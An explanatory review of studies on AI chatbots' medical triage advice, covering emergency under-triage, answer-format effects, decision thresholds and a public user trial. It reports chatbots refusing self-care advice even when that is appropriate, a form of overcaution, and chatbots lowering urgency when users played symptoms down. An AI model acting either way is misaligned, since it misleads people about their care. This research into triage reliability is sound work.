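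Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that their vignettes were complete and clearly written, while real patients leave things out and contradict themselves. They argue that if the tool misses half of the emergencies in clear descriptions, its performance on messy ones is "unlikely to be superior". They were more cautious in their reply to reviewers, where they called their results potentially optimistic but said that only a direct test could show the size and direction of any difference. Trials with members of the public show that people leave out important facts, but a chatbot that is free to ask questions can recover some of them.

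Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. They took one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, without a relative's remark or an obstacle to care, and gave it to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats:

- the original prompt, with its forced letter
- a rewrite in a patient's own style, answered in free text
- the original wording without the exam instructions, answered in free text
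- the patient-style rewrite, answered with a single letter

A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. The final rewrites kept every medical fact. Two language models then judged each free-text answer and assigned it a letter.

Across all 60 vignettes, the format made little difference. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt, 78.7% for patient-style messages answered in free text, and 84.4% for the same messages answered with a letter. The patient's style of writing did not lower accuracy by itself, at least when the message was complete. The differences were much larger on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency department, with the second judge's count in brackets where the judges disagreed.

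| Emergency | Original prompt | Patient style, free text | Original wording, free text | Patient style, forced letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 (6) of 12 | 1 (5) of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 7 (8) of 12 | 5 (6) of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
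| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 35% | 21% |

The right comparison for these rates is ChatGPT Health's result on the single variants that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, where it under-triaged one of the four. The 52% is not comparable because it covers all 16 variants of each vignette.

### Why "be seen today" counted as a miss

Free text tripled the models' measured miss rate, although OpenAI's objection might suggest it would lower it. The form of the answers largely explains the increase. Given the symptoms of ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically replied that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check.

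The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice. Here the main recommendation was to be seen today. The scale has no letter for that, since C means within 24 to 48 hours and D means the emergency department now, so the judges had to choose between them. C counted as a missed emergency, and every free-text miss on these four vignettes was a C.

The measured miss rate can depend heavily on how a judge does this rounding. The two judges read the same six answers to the ketoacidosis case that described only symptoms, in its original wording. One decided that a single answer sent the patient to the emergency department, and the other decided that five did, so the miss rate was either 83% or 17%.

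By a keyword count, 60% of all free-text answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information the model lacked, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. A physician who read a sample of 23 answers rated 20 safe. Two of the 23 were about these emergencies, and the physician considered C the appropriate level for both.

A conditional answer leaves part of the judgement to the user. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" works well for someone with a meter and a clear threshold. "Go if the pain came on suddenly" might work for the woman with the headache, but only if she read that far and saw that it applied to her. A doctor would ask her how the pain started and then decide. Neither a miss nor a success is a fair score for such advice, because its value depends on what the user does next.

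### How far the replication goes

The first version of this replication had a bolder title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. It used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models scored 6.4 points higher on natural messages than on exam-style prompts. In one asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to pick a letter, but all three recommended it every time in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

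Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed their conclusion after testing the original vignettes, because the overall effect reversed and free-text answers to patient-style messages scored 3.1 points below the original prompt. They identified three problems with the earlier experiment. It had changed the background instructions and the answer format together, so it could not separate their effects. Its ketoacidosis patient was much more obviously ill than the one in the original vignette, with vomiting, rapid breathing and three days without insulin. Judges had assessed only the free-text answers. They have withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation improves triage, and the paper's new title includes the phrase "not only model capability".

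Even the narrower version is limited, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. One passage in the paper describes the advice as identical in free text and as a letter, which the design cannot establish. A model that writes "be seen today" in one conversation and picks the letter D in another may have given different advice. The researchers also tested the companies' models directly, without access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not confirm or refute the original 33 misses.

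The format does not explain all of the results either. When the asthma patient's message contained only symptoms, most answers fell below D in every format. The models may have missed an emergency, or the gold standard may be wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues had removed the oxygen, airflow and carbon dioxide readings from this version but kept the same correct answer. The physician who audited the replication did not agree that a man who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to the emergency department immediately. That is one physician's opinion against that of three who had consulted guidelines, but the disagreement matters because this version accounts for 15 of the 33 misses.

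The 13 misses on the version with findings are harder to excuse because the message included evidence of failing breathing. But all six models in the replication, given the original prompt, sent this patient to the emergency department every time. The clearest failure in the February study therefore seems specific to ChatGPT Health as it was in January 2026, rather than common to chatbots in general.

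Related work on small models suggests where the answer format has its effect. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three models with publicly available weights, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a case was an emergency. While the models processed the patient's description, the classifiers did this almost perfectly, and equally well whether the prompt asked for a letter or free text. Just before the model chose its letter, the signal was weaker, and the internal features that the researchers had linked to medical content were inactive.

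So these models had detected the urgency of the case, and the format seemed to affect how they turned it into an answer. The smallest model was 16.7 points more accurate in free text, while the larger Gemma model was 10 points less accurate. When the judges could also label an answer "deferred" because it depended on missing information, such answers explained little of the gap. Most of the differences were between neighbouring levels of urgency. Conditional advice is therefore a bigger scoring problem for the larger commercial models, which give it much more often.

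### Psychiatric emergencies and later tests

A test with more varied emergencies found far fewer misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The cases included suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders, drug withdrawal and sudden confusion. A language model wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. The chatbots received each case as one long message from the patient or someone who knew them, with all the relevant facts included.

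The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their explanations often described the person's severe deterioration but cited the absence of current violence or active intention to die. This resembles the asthma case, where ChatGPT Health identified a dangerous sign but relied on the absence of a more obvious one. As in that study, the chatbots' stated confidence was no guide to accuracy, since it was high in all 23 wrong answers.

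The chatbots achieved this low miss rate partly by being very cautious. Of their 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate it the most. Fifty clinicians also rated the vignettes. The miss rate was somewhat higher, at 8.1%, on vignettes that at least three quarters of the raters considered emergencies.

In this study, the chatbots did not miss more emergencies when they answered in free text. In a second run, the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for one sentence on what to do next, including when to get any medical assessment. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% in the main test. A single sentence with a stated time leaves little room for the conditional plans that caused problems in the replication, which may explain the difference. Microsoft, which sells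 a competing health chatbot, employs two of the authors and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes to test whether the tool had failed to recognise emergencies or had recognised them but required too high a probability before advising emergency care. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what it recommended. A model that gives a high probability but still advises waiting has a problem with its threshold for action rather than its medical knowledge.

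Decision theory gives a formula for that threshold. If the harm from a missed emergency is M and the harm from an unnecessary hospital visit is V, a patient should go to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above V / (V + M). If a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose that migraine is 2.5 times as likely as a bleed for the woman with the headache, and that these are the only two possibilities. The probability of a bleed is then 1/3.5, or about 29%, so she should go to hospital even though migraine is more likely.

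ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, ranked patients well by risk. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms.

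Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding hospital visits, which is plausible but does not explain all of it. At the same rate of false alarms, decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. The researchers could not investigate why, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions. The main analysis by Yamin and colleagues also covered only the same two emergency conditions, so the 94% to 100% figures are based on as narrow a range of emergencies as the 52%.

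Other results also show that the miss rate varies widely between tools. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test in which OpenEvidence, a reference tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the original benchmark. A November 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, compared three newer models on questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk answers from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Such misses have become less common in the best models but still occur.

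### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs many different emergencies, since repeating the same few with small changes adds little information. Even with 28 distinct emergencies and 15 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval in the psychiatric study ran from 1.8% to 15.9%. The cases should include illnesses that become dangerous over hours as well as those that are obvious at once, and researchers should report each condition separately so that no single one dominates the average. The test should also include non-emergencies, to show how much over-triage comes with a low miss rate.

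The scale should have a same-day level, and conditional advice should get its own score. Judges could record what the patient should do now, what would make the case more urgent, and whether a layperson could check for that at home. Running the same cases with free-text answers and with answers limited to a letter choice would show how much the format affects the result. Where physicians disagree about the correct level, as they did over the asthma patient, researchers should report the miss rate under each opinion.

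Above all, the chatbot must be able to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted answers, which they consider the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. Researchers would write the patient's replies in advance and score the advice at the end of the conversation. For the woman with the headache, the opening message would mention only a bad migraine. The script would also include that the pain peaked within a minute, but she would reveal this only if the chatbot asked how the headache began. A chatbot that never asked would have to advise her without that information, as it would in ordinary use.

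Scripts keep the test fair because every chatbot can draw on the same facts and no second language model has to improvise the patient's part. They cannot reproduce a frightened person who misunderstands the question or stops reading, so tests with real users would still have to follow. Researchers should test both the product the public uses and the model behind it, record the date, and repeat the test after major updates. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test within four days of the launch, and by the summer nobody outside OpenAI could retest that version.

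## Do chatbots send people to a doctor too often, and how much caution is right?

ChatGPT's models usually tell people to see a doctor even when they could safely look after themselves at home. Some excess caution is right, because a missed emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. How much is right depends on how likely an emergency is and on the harm each mistake would do, which varies from person to person.

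### Twenty-two versions of ChatGPT

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 real cases to 22 versions of the models behind ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2. The cases were the forum posts that Kopka's group had earlier used to compare symptom checkers with laypeople. Two were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor but not an emergency department, and 13 were suitable for self-care. Each version classified every case ten times, giving 9,900 answers.

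The best version, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4.1 nano, was right 44% of the time. Self-care cases made up 29% of the set but accounted for 70% of the errors. No version ever gave the right answer for three of the 13 self-care cases. The table compares four versions with a fixed rule of telling everyone to see a doctor within a week.

| Version or rule | Correct overall | Advised care when needed | Advised self-care when appropriate |
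| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 100% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 74% | 99% | 15% |
| o4-mini-high | 69% | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 52% | 100% | 1% |
| Always "see a doctor this week" | 67% | 100% | 0% |

The fixed rule is right for the 30 non-emergency cases and wrong for the other 15. Its accuracy of 67% would beat the 22 versions' average of 63%, even though it would send neither emergency to hospital, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness. The top scorer, o1-mini, did well mainly because it recommended an ordinary appointment for nearly all the cases that needed one. For minor complaints, o4-mini-high gave much better advice, but it told people to stay at home in 14% of its answers on cases that needed care.

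Newer versions did not steadily improve. Over-triage made up all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, 69% of o4-mini-high's and 99% of those by GPT-5.2 with reasoning. GPT-5.2 with reasoning also sent to an emergency department about three in ten of the cases that needed only an ordinary appointment.

The study included only two emergencies, so it cannot show which versions are safe. GPT-5 was the only model that ever missed an emergency, with two misses in 20 attempts without reasoning and three with it. The prompt also ruled out follow-up questions, as in the ChatGPT Health test.

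*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with practising physicians. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, although GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall (91.7% against 90.5%).

### Different answers to the same question

In the 22-version study, GPT-5 was right in some runs and wrong in others on 42% of cases, according to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. A user normally sees only one answer, but the same message can produce different advice because a language model picks each word partly at random. This is especially likely when a case is borderline between two levels of care.

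The number of runs strongly affects this figure. If a model gave the right answer to a case 95% of the time, ten runs would include at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, but two runs would disagree less than 10% of the time. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used two runs several days apart and found the advice clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. In the psychiatric triage test, Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each message three times with the randomness turned down, and all three answers matched 91% of the time.

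Consistent advice can still be bad. On each case, GPT-4.5 was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten, but it never recommended self-care when that was all a person needed. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found the opposite fault in a test on Japanese cases. Reducing the randomness made the model's answers more repeatable, but it still under-triaged people with red-flag symptoms.

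Kopka and colleagues also tried combining the ten answers. Taking the least urgent answer raised overall accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points and accuracy on self-care cases by 14 points. With o4-mini-high, self-care accuracy rose from 48% to 77%. Taking the most common answer made almost no difference, and taking the most urgent lowered accuracy by 6 points.

The researchers warn users against running a model several times and following its least urgent answer, because this could miss a real emergency. If a model recognises an emergency in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, all the runs in a set of ten will recognise it only 35% of the time. In the other 65%, at least one run will miss it, and the least urgent answer will not be urgent enough.

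Wording can also change the advice. When Gourabathina and colleagues rewrote cases in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers also looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewrite, while the physicians' accuracy did not fall.

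### Prompts modelled on expert reasoning

Better prompts can reduce excess caution in some models. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, tested two prompts based on research into how people decide under uncertainty.

The first prompt draws on recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that people act quickly in familiar situations by matching the situation to a typical case, imagining carrying out the usual response, and changing the plan if it would not work. The second draws on data-frame theory, in which people form an initial explanation, or frame, look for facts that contradict it, and revise or replace it if necessary. Each prompt told the model to reason as its theory describes before choosing a level of care. Ten models answered the same 45 cases ten times under each prompt and under a plain one, giving 13,500 answers.

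| Correct answers, average of ten models | Plain prompt | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies (2 cases) | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Non-emergency cases (30) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Self-care cases (13) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Overall | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Nearly all the improvement was in self-care cases, where the models were still wrong most of the time. Some results also got worse, which the averages don't show. With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 44% on self-care cases but fell from 90% to 83% on non-emergency cases. With the data-frame prompt, it missed an emergency in four of 20 attempts.

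Neither prompt helped GPT-5.2. With or without reasoning, it recommended self-care correctly in no more than about 3% of attempts. Kopka and Feufel suggest that this version had shifted towards recommending professional care, and that prompts do not change this. A prompt that works on one version may therefore not work on the next.

The same short instruction can make one model more cautious and another less. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models with and without an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend professional care to 5.5% of the people who needed it, down from 23.3%. But it recommended such care unnecessarily or too early in 56.9% of the other cases, up from 43.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed needed care more often with the instruction and recommended unnecessary care less often.

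Developers can also make a model follow triage rules that clinicians already use. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system that selects one of the guidelines telephone nurses follow and works through its questions. It rated at most 2% of cases as more urgent than they were, compared with up to 50% when models answered directly. The researchers work for Vstorm, the company behind the system, and tested it on short intake notes rather than on conversations with the public.

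### How likely must an emergency be?

The earlier formula for when to go to hospital comes from a model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they wanted to know how likely a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same idea to other decisions, including whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care.

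Let p be the probability that a case is an emergency. C_over is the cost of a needless referral, and C_under is the cost of missing an emergency. C_under includes only the harm that prompt care would have prevented, since some patients die even if they reach hospital quickly. Each choice then has an expected cost:

- staying at home: p × C_under
- referral: (1 − p) × C_over

Referral is better when p × C_under is greater than (1 − p) × C_over. Rearranging gives the threshold:

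p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The threshold was about 9% at the ten-to-one ratio used earlier. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and up to 100 needless referrals are acceptable for each emergency caught. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the threshold is also lower for severely ill people, because withholding treatment does them more harm, and that clinicians and informed patients weigh the same risks differently.

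A chatbot needs separate thresholds for recommending a doctor over home care and for recommending an emergency department over a doctor. It can be too cautious about the first and too lax about the second, as ChatGPT Health was when it sent most home-care cases to a doctor but missed half of the emergency cases in the main test.

Developers may be able to correct a chatbot's thresholds for urgency without giving it more medical knowledge. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots ranked psychiatric cases by urgency in much the same order but set the boundaries between levels in different places. The researchers worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as reading one level of urgency as the level below, and applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and none of the 13 chatbots recognised fewer emergencies. The corrections might work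 less well on new cases.

### A worked example with 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 people consult a tool and 1% of them have an emergency. The tool catches 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly reassures 80% of everyone else (its specificity). It sends 90 of the 100 people with an emergency for care and misses the other 10. It also needlessly sends 1,980 of the 9,900 people without one. In all, it refers 2,070 people, of whom about 4%, or one in 23, have an emergency.

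A tool whose referrals are 96% needless sounds far too cautious. But suppose that a needless referral costs one unit and a miss costs 100:

| Policy | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the tool | 10 | 1,980 | 2,980 |
| Send everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Send no one | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

Following the tool costs less than a third as much as sending everyone or sending no one. Those two alternatives cost nearly the same because the share of emergencies, 1%, is almost exactly the break-even point for this cost ratio.

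The best policy depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. Someone the tool refers has a one in 23 chance of an emergency, so going is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 22 times as bad as a wasted trip. Someone it reassures has a one in 793 chance, so going is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 792 times as bad. Sending no one would therefore do the least harm if the ratio were below 22, and sending everyone would if it were above 792.

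### Why constant advice carries no information

In this example, the estimated chance of an emergency starts at 1% for every user. The tool's advice raises that estimate to about 4% or lowers it to about 0.1%. A tool that sent everyone to a doctor would leave it at 1%, because users would get the same advice whatever their symptoms.

Nine of the 22 ChatGPT versions came close to this when choosing between self-care and a doctor, because they never recommended self-care when it was right. GPT-4.1 did worse than always recommending a doctor would have done. It told people to stay at home in 6% of its answers on cases that needed care, and never when self-care was enough, so its self-care advice was always wrong. The nine versions still distinguished emergencies from ordinary appointments, but that doesn't help someone deciding whether to see a doctor at all. Kopka told HealthCapital that a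 system whose recommendation is almost always the same "no longer offers any real guidance".

Constant caution can also do harm. Kopka and colleagues warn that it may increase anxiety in people who already worry about their health and teach others that every minor symptom needs a doctor. Users might instead learn to ignore the advice, including when it is right. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians do this with medication alerts, often overriding them because so many are inappropriate.

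When the right advice is unclear, a chatbot can often ask a question before recommending a visit. The question is worth asking if the answer could move the probability across the threshold. In the invented figures used earlier, a woman who reports only a bad migraine has about a 2% chance of a bleed, which rises to 29% if she adds that the pain peaked within a minute. If the threshold is 9%, her answer changes the advice from staying at home to going to hospital.

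Models often fail to ask for more information when they should. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, they asked in only 19% of such cases without the safety instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. A language model helped write these cases, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked them, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

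### Who pays for each mistake?

The user bears most of the harm from a missed emergency. A needless referral burdens the user with fees, lost wages, travel and worry, but it also takes up health service staff time and, if emergency departments become crowded, harms other patients.

The company behind the chatbot has different incentives. A missed emergency could bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, but a needless appointment does it almost no harm. If the company treats a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral, its threshold for referral is about 0.01%. In the worked example, it would prefer to send everyone to a doctor, even though users would be better off following the tool's advice.

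Fear of liability could explain why so many versions rarely recommend self-care, but the evidence is indirect. Kopka and colleagues suggest that built-in safety measures may discourage such advice, and Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that safety training or media attention to mental health risks may have made chatbots more cautious. Neither team could examine how the companies set their thresholds. Fear of liability also does not easily explain why ChatGPT Health told people with serious asthma attacks to wait a day or more.

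For someone who cannot afford care, a needless referral may mean debt or missed rent. Suppose it does ten times as much harm to this person as to the users in the example, while a missed emergency is as bad as before. The ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a needless referral falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for seeking care rises from about 1% to 9%. Someone the tool refers has a 1 in 23 chance of an emergency (about 4%), which is now too low to justify going. For 10,000 people in this position, following the tool would do more than twice as much harm as ignoring it.

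Such differences matter much less when the probability of a serious problem is high. With a 29% chance of a bleed, the woman with the headache should go to hospital as long as a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless visit. It is for almost anyone, insured or not. Poverty can also make a miss worse, for instance if someone has no regular doctor who might notice the problem later.

A chatbot should therefore not lower the urgency just because a user mentions money. It can say how serious the risk is and, when there is time, suggest a cheaper safe option, such as a nurse helpline or a community clinic. *SIM-UT* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations, chatbots often recognised an emergency at first but lowered its urgency when users played it down with arguments such as the cost of a wasted trip or the difficulty of getting to a clinic.

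By contrast, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect when a patient mentioned problems with insurance, transport or work. But their estimates were imprecise, and the patient never pushed back against the advice.

### How case mix changes the verdict

A tool that behaves the same way in two studies can look too cautious in one and too lax in the other, because the mix of cases affects which error is more common. A tool can over-triage only cases that are not emergencies, and under-triage only cases that need more than self-care.

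The table shows how large the effect can be by applying ChatGPT Health's error rates from the February test, level by level, to two invented groups of patients.

| Home care / doctor within weeks / doctor within 24–48 hours / emergency | Advice too urgent | Advice not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly minor: 50% / 30% / 19% / 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Mostly serious: 5% / 10% / 35% / 50% | 11% | 27% |

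A researcher using the first group would report that the tool wastes doctors' time, while one using the second would report that it is dangerous. The mix of conditions within each level also matters, since ChatGPT Health's results for asthma and stroke were very different.

The same effect makes it hard to compare published studies. Only two of the 45 cases in the 22-version study were emergencies, so underrating the urgency of emergencies could hardly affect its results. The respiratory study used equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, and states that this mix does not represent what patients ask. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was too urgent for eight of those 150 questions and not urgent enough for seven, which makes it look well balanced. The case mix only partly explains this result, because the test also accepted a range of answers for some questions and included routine ones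 about managing an illness.

The proportion of referrals that are correct also depends on how many users have an emergency. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 53% of the referrals in the worked example would be correct if 20% of users had an emergency, compared with 4% if only 1% did. Publishing error rates for each level of urgency lets a health service recalculate the totals for its own patients.

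To do that for chatbots, researchers would need to know how often users have emergencies. Forum posts are an imperfect guide because people who post have already decided that a symptom is worth asking about. Companies could estimate how often emergencies occur from their own chatbots' conversations. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or conditions, but that figure does not show how many were urgent.

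## What happens when ordinary people do the asking?

In most of the earlier tests, researchers entered the case and scored the whole answer. A person at home has to decide what to type and then what to believe. In the main trial with members of the public, people using a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources, although the same chatbots did better when tested without them. In another trial, people did improve after seeing a symptom checker's advice. Studies of newer chatbots have had some good results, but mostly on satisfaction or behaviour rather than correct decisions.

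### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The conditions included a cold, hay fever, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. Their combined lists became the gold standard for naming conditions.

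The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the NHS website. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Most completed two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

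The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no user in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
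| User chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in about a third. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If exactly a third of chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's answers would have. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous "red flag" conditions.

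The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care. About 43% of all choices were right, roughly twice the rate expected from random guessing among five levels. Users could get less correct advice from the models on this question, since the models averaged only 56.3% when tested alone, and Llama 3 alone did not significantly outperform its own users.

In a summary of the trial, the Oxford team writes that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care, which the groups did equally well. The trial also had no group that had to rely on judgement alone.

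The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong guesses did not lower the score, so a model that listed five conditions had a better chance than a person who listed one. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. This matters less when comparing chatbot users with the control group, since both had the same instructions.

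Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chatbots tested alone often recommend too much care, but this doesn't guarantee that their users will choose cautiously. The mix of scenarios probably also contributed to the underestimates.

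### Where the information got lost

When given the full scenario, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with users, they did so about 69% of the time, and users named a relevant condition in about 34% of their final answers. The rate fell by about 26 percentage points when users did the asking, and by another 35 points between the conversations and the final answers.

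To investigate the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The sample is small, but omissions were easy to make because the scenarios included details of the patient's work, habits and medical history, and participants had to judge what mattered.

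People also leave things out when no researcher is involved. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 real health conversations with general chatbots and found that users sometimes gave incomplete context. Users also asked leading questions, which can encourage a chatbot to agree with what the user already believes. Some of the Oxford participants asked such questions too, for example whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

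In the most striking transcripts, which concern a subarachnoid haemorrhage, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The woman who typed "bad migraine" also left out the sudden onset. GPT-4o's advice to the first participant was still dangerous, because the symptoms described can also indicate meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked how the pain began.

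The second loss happened when users failed to choose the right condition after a chatbot had suggested it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A doctor who saw the same list would know which conditions to rule out and how.

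The chatbots made this choice harder by mixing good advice with mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in Britain. Some users coped well, including one with the kidney stone scenario who steered Llama 3 away from an early misreading and reached the right conclusion.

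Others relied on how the chatbot sounded. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care, yet after the trial they were more likely to say they would recommend language models for medical use.

Evidence on how often people follow chatbots' advice in daily life is mixed. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Just under half of those 63 had followed the advice and about a fifth had checked it elsewhere, both lower shares than for search engines. Other research has found that a large majority of users follow chatbots' personal advice, even when the stakes are high.

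### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often report models' scores on medical exams. The Oxford researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, covering the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. But a high score on questions about a condition was a poor predictor of how participants would do with the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

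This makes sense given where the information was lost. An exam question, like a vignette, already contains the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether a model can get them from a layperson or whether that person will understand the reply.

Simulated patients seem closer to real use, but they did much better than the human participants. The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o as the patient. They gave it the scenario and told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use simple language and should not invent symptoms. It then talked to each of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%.

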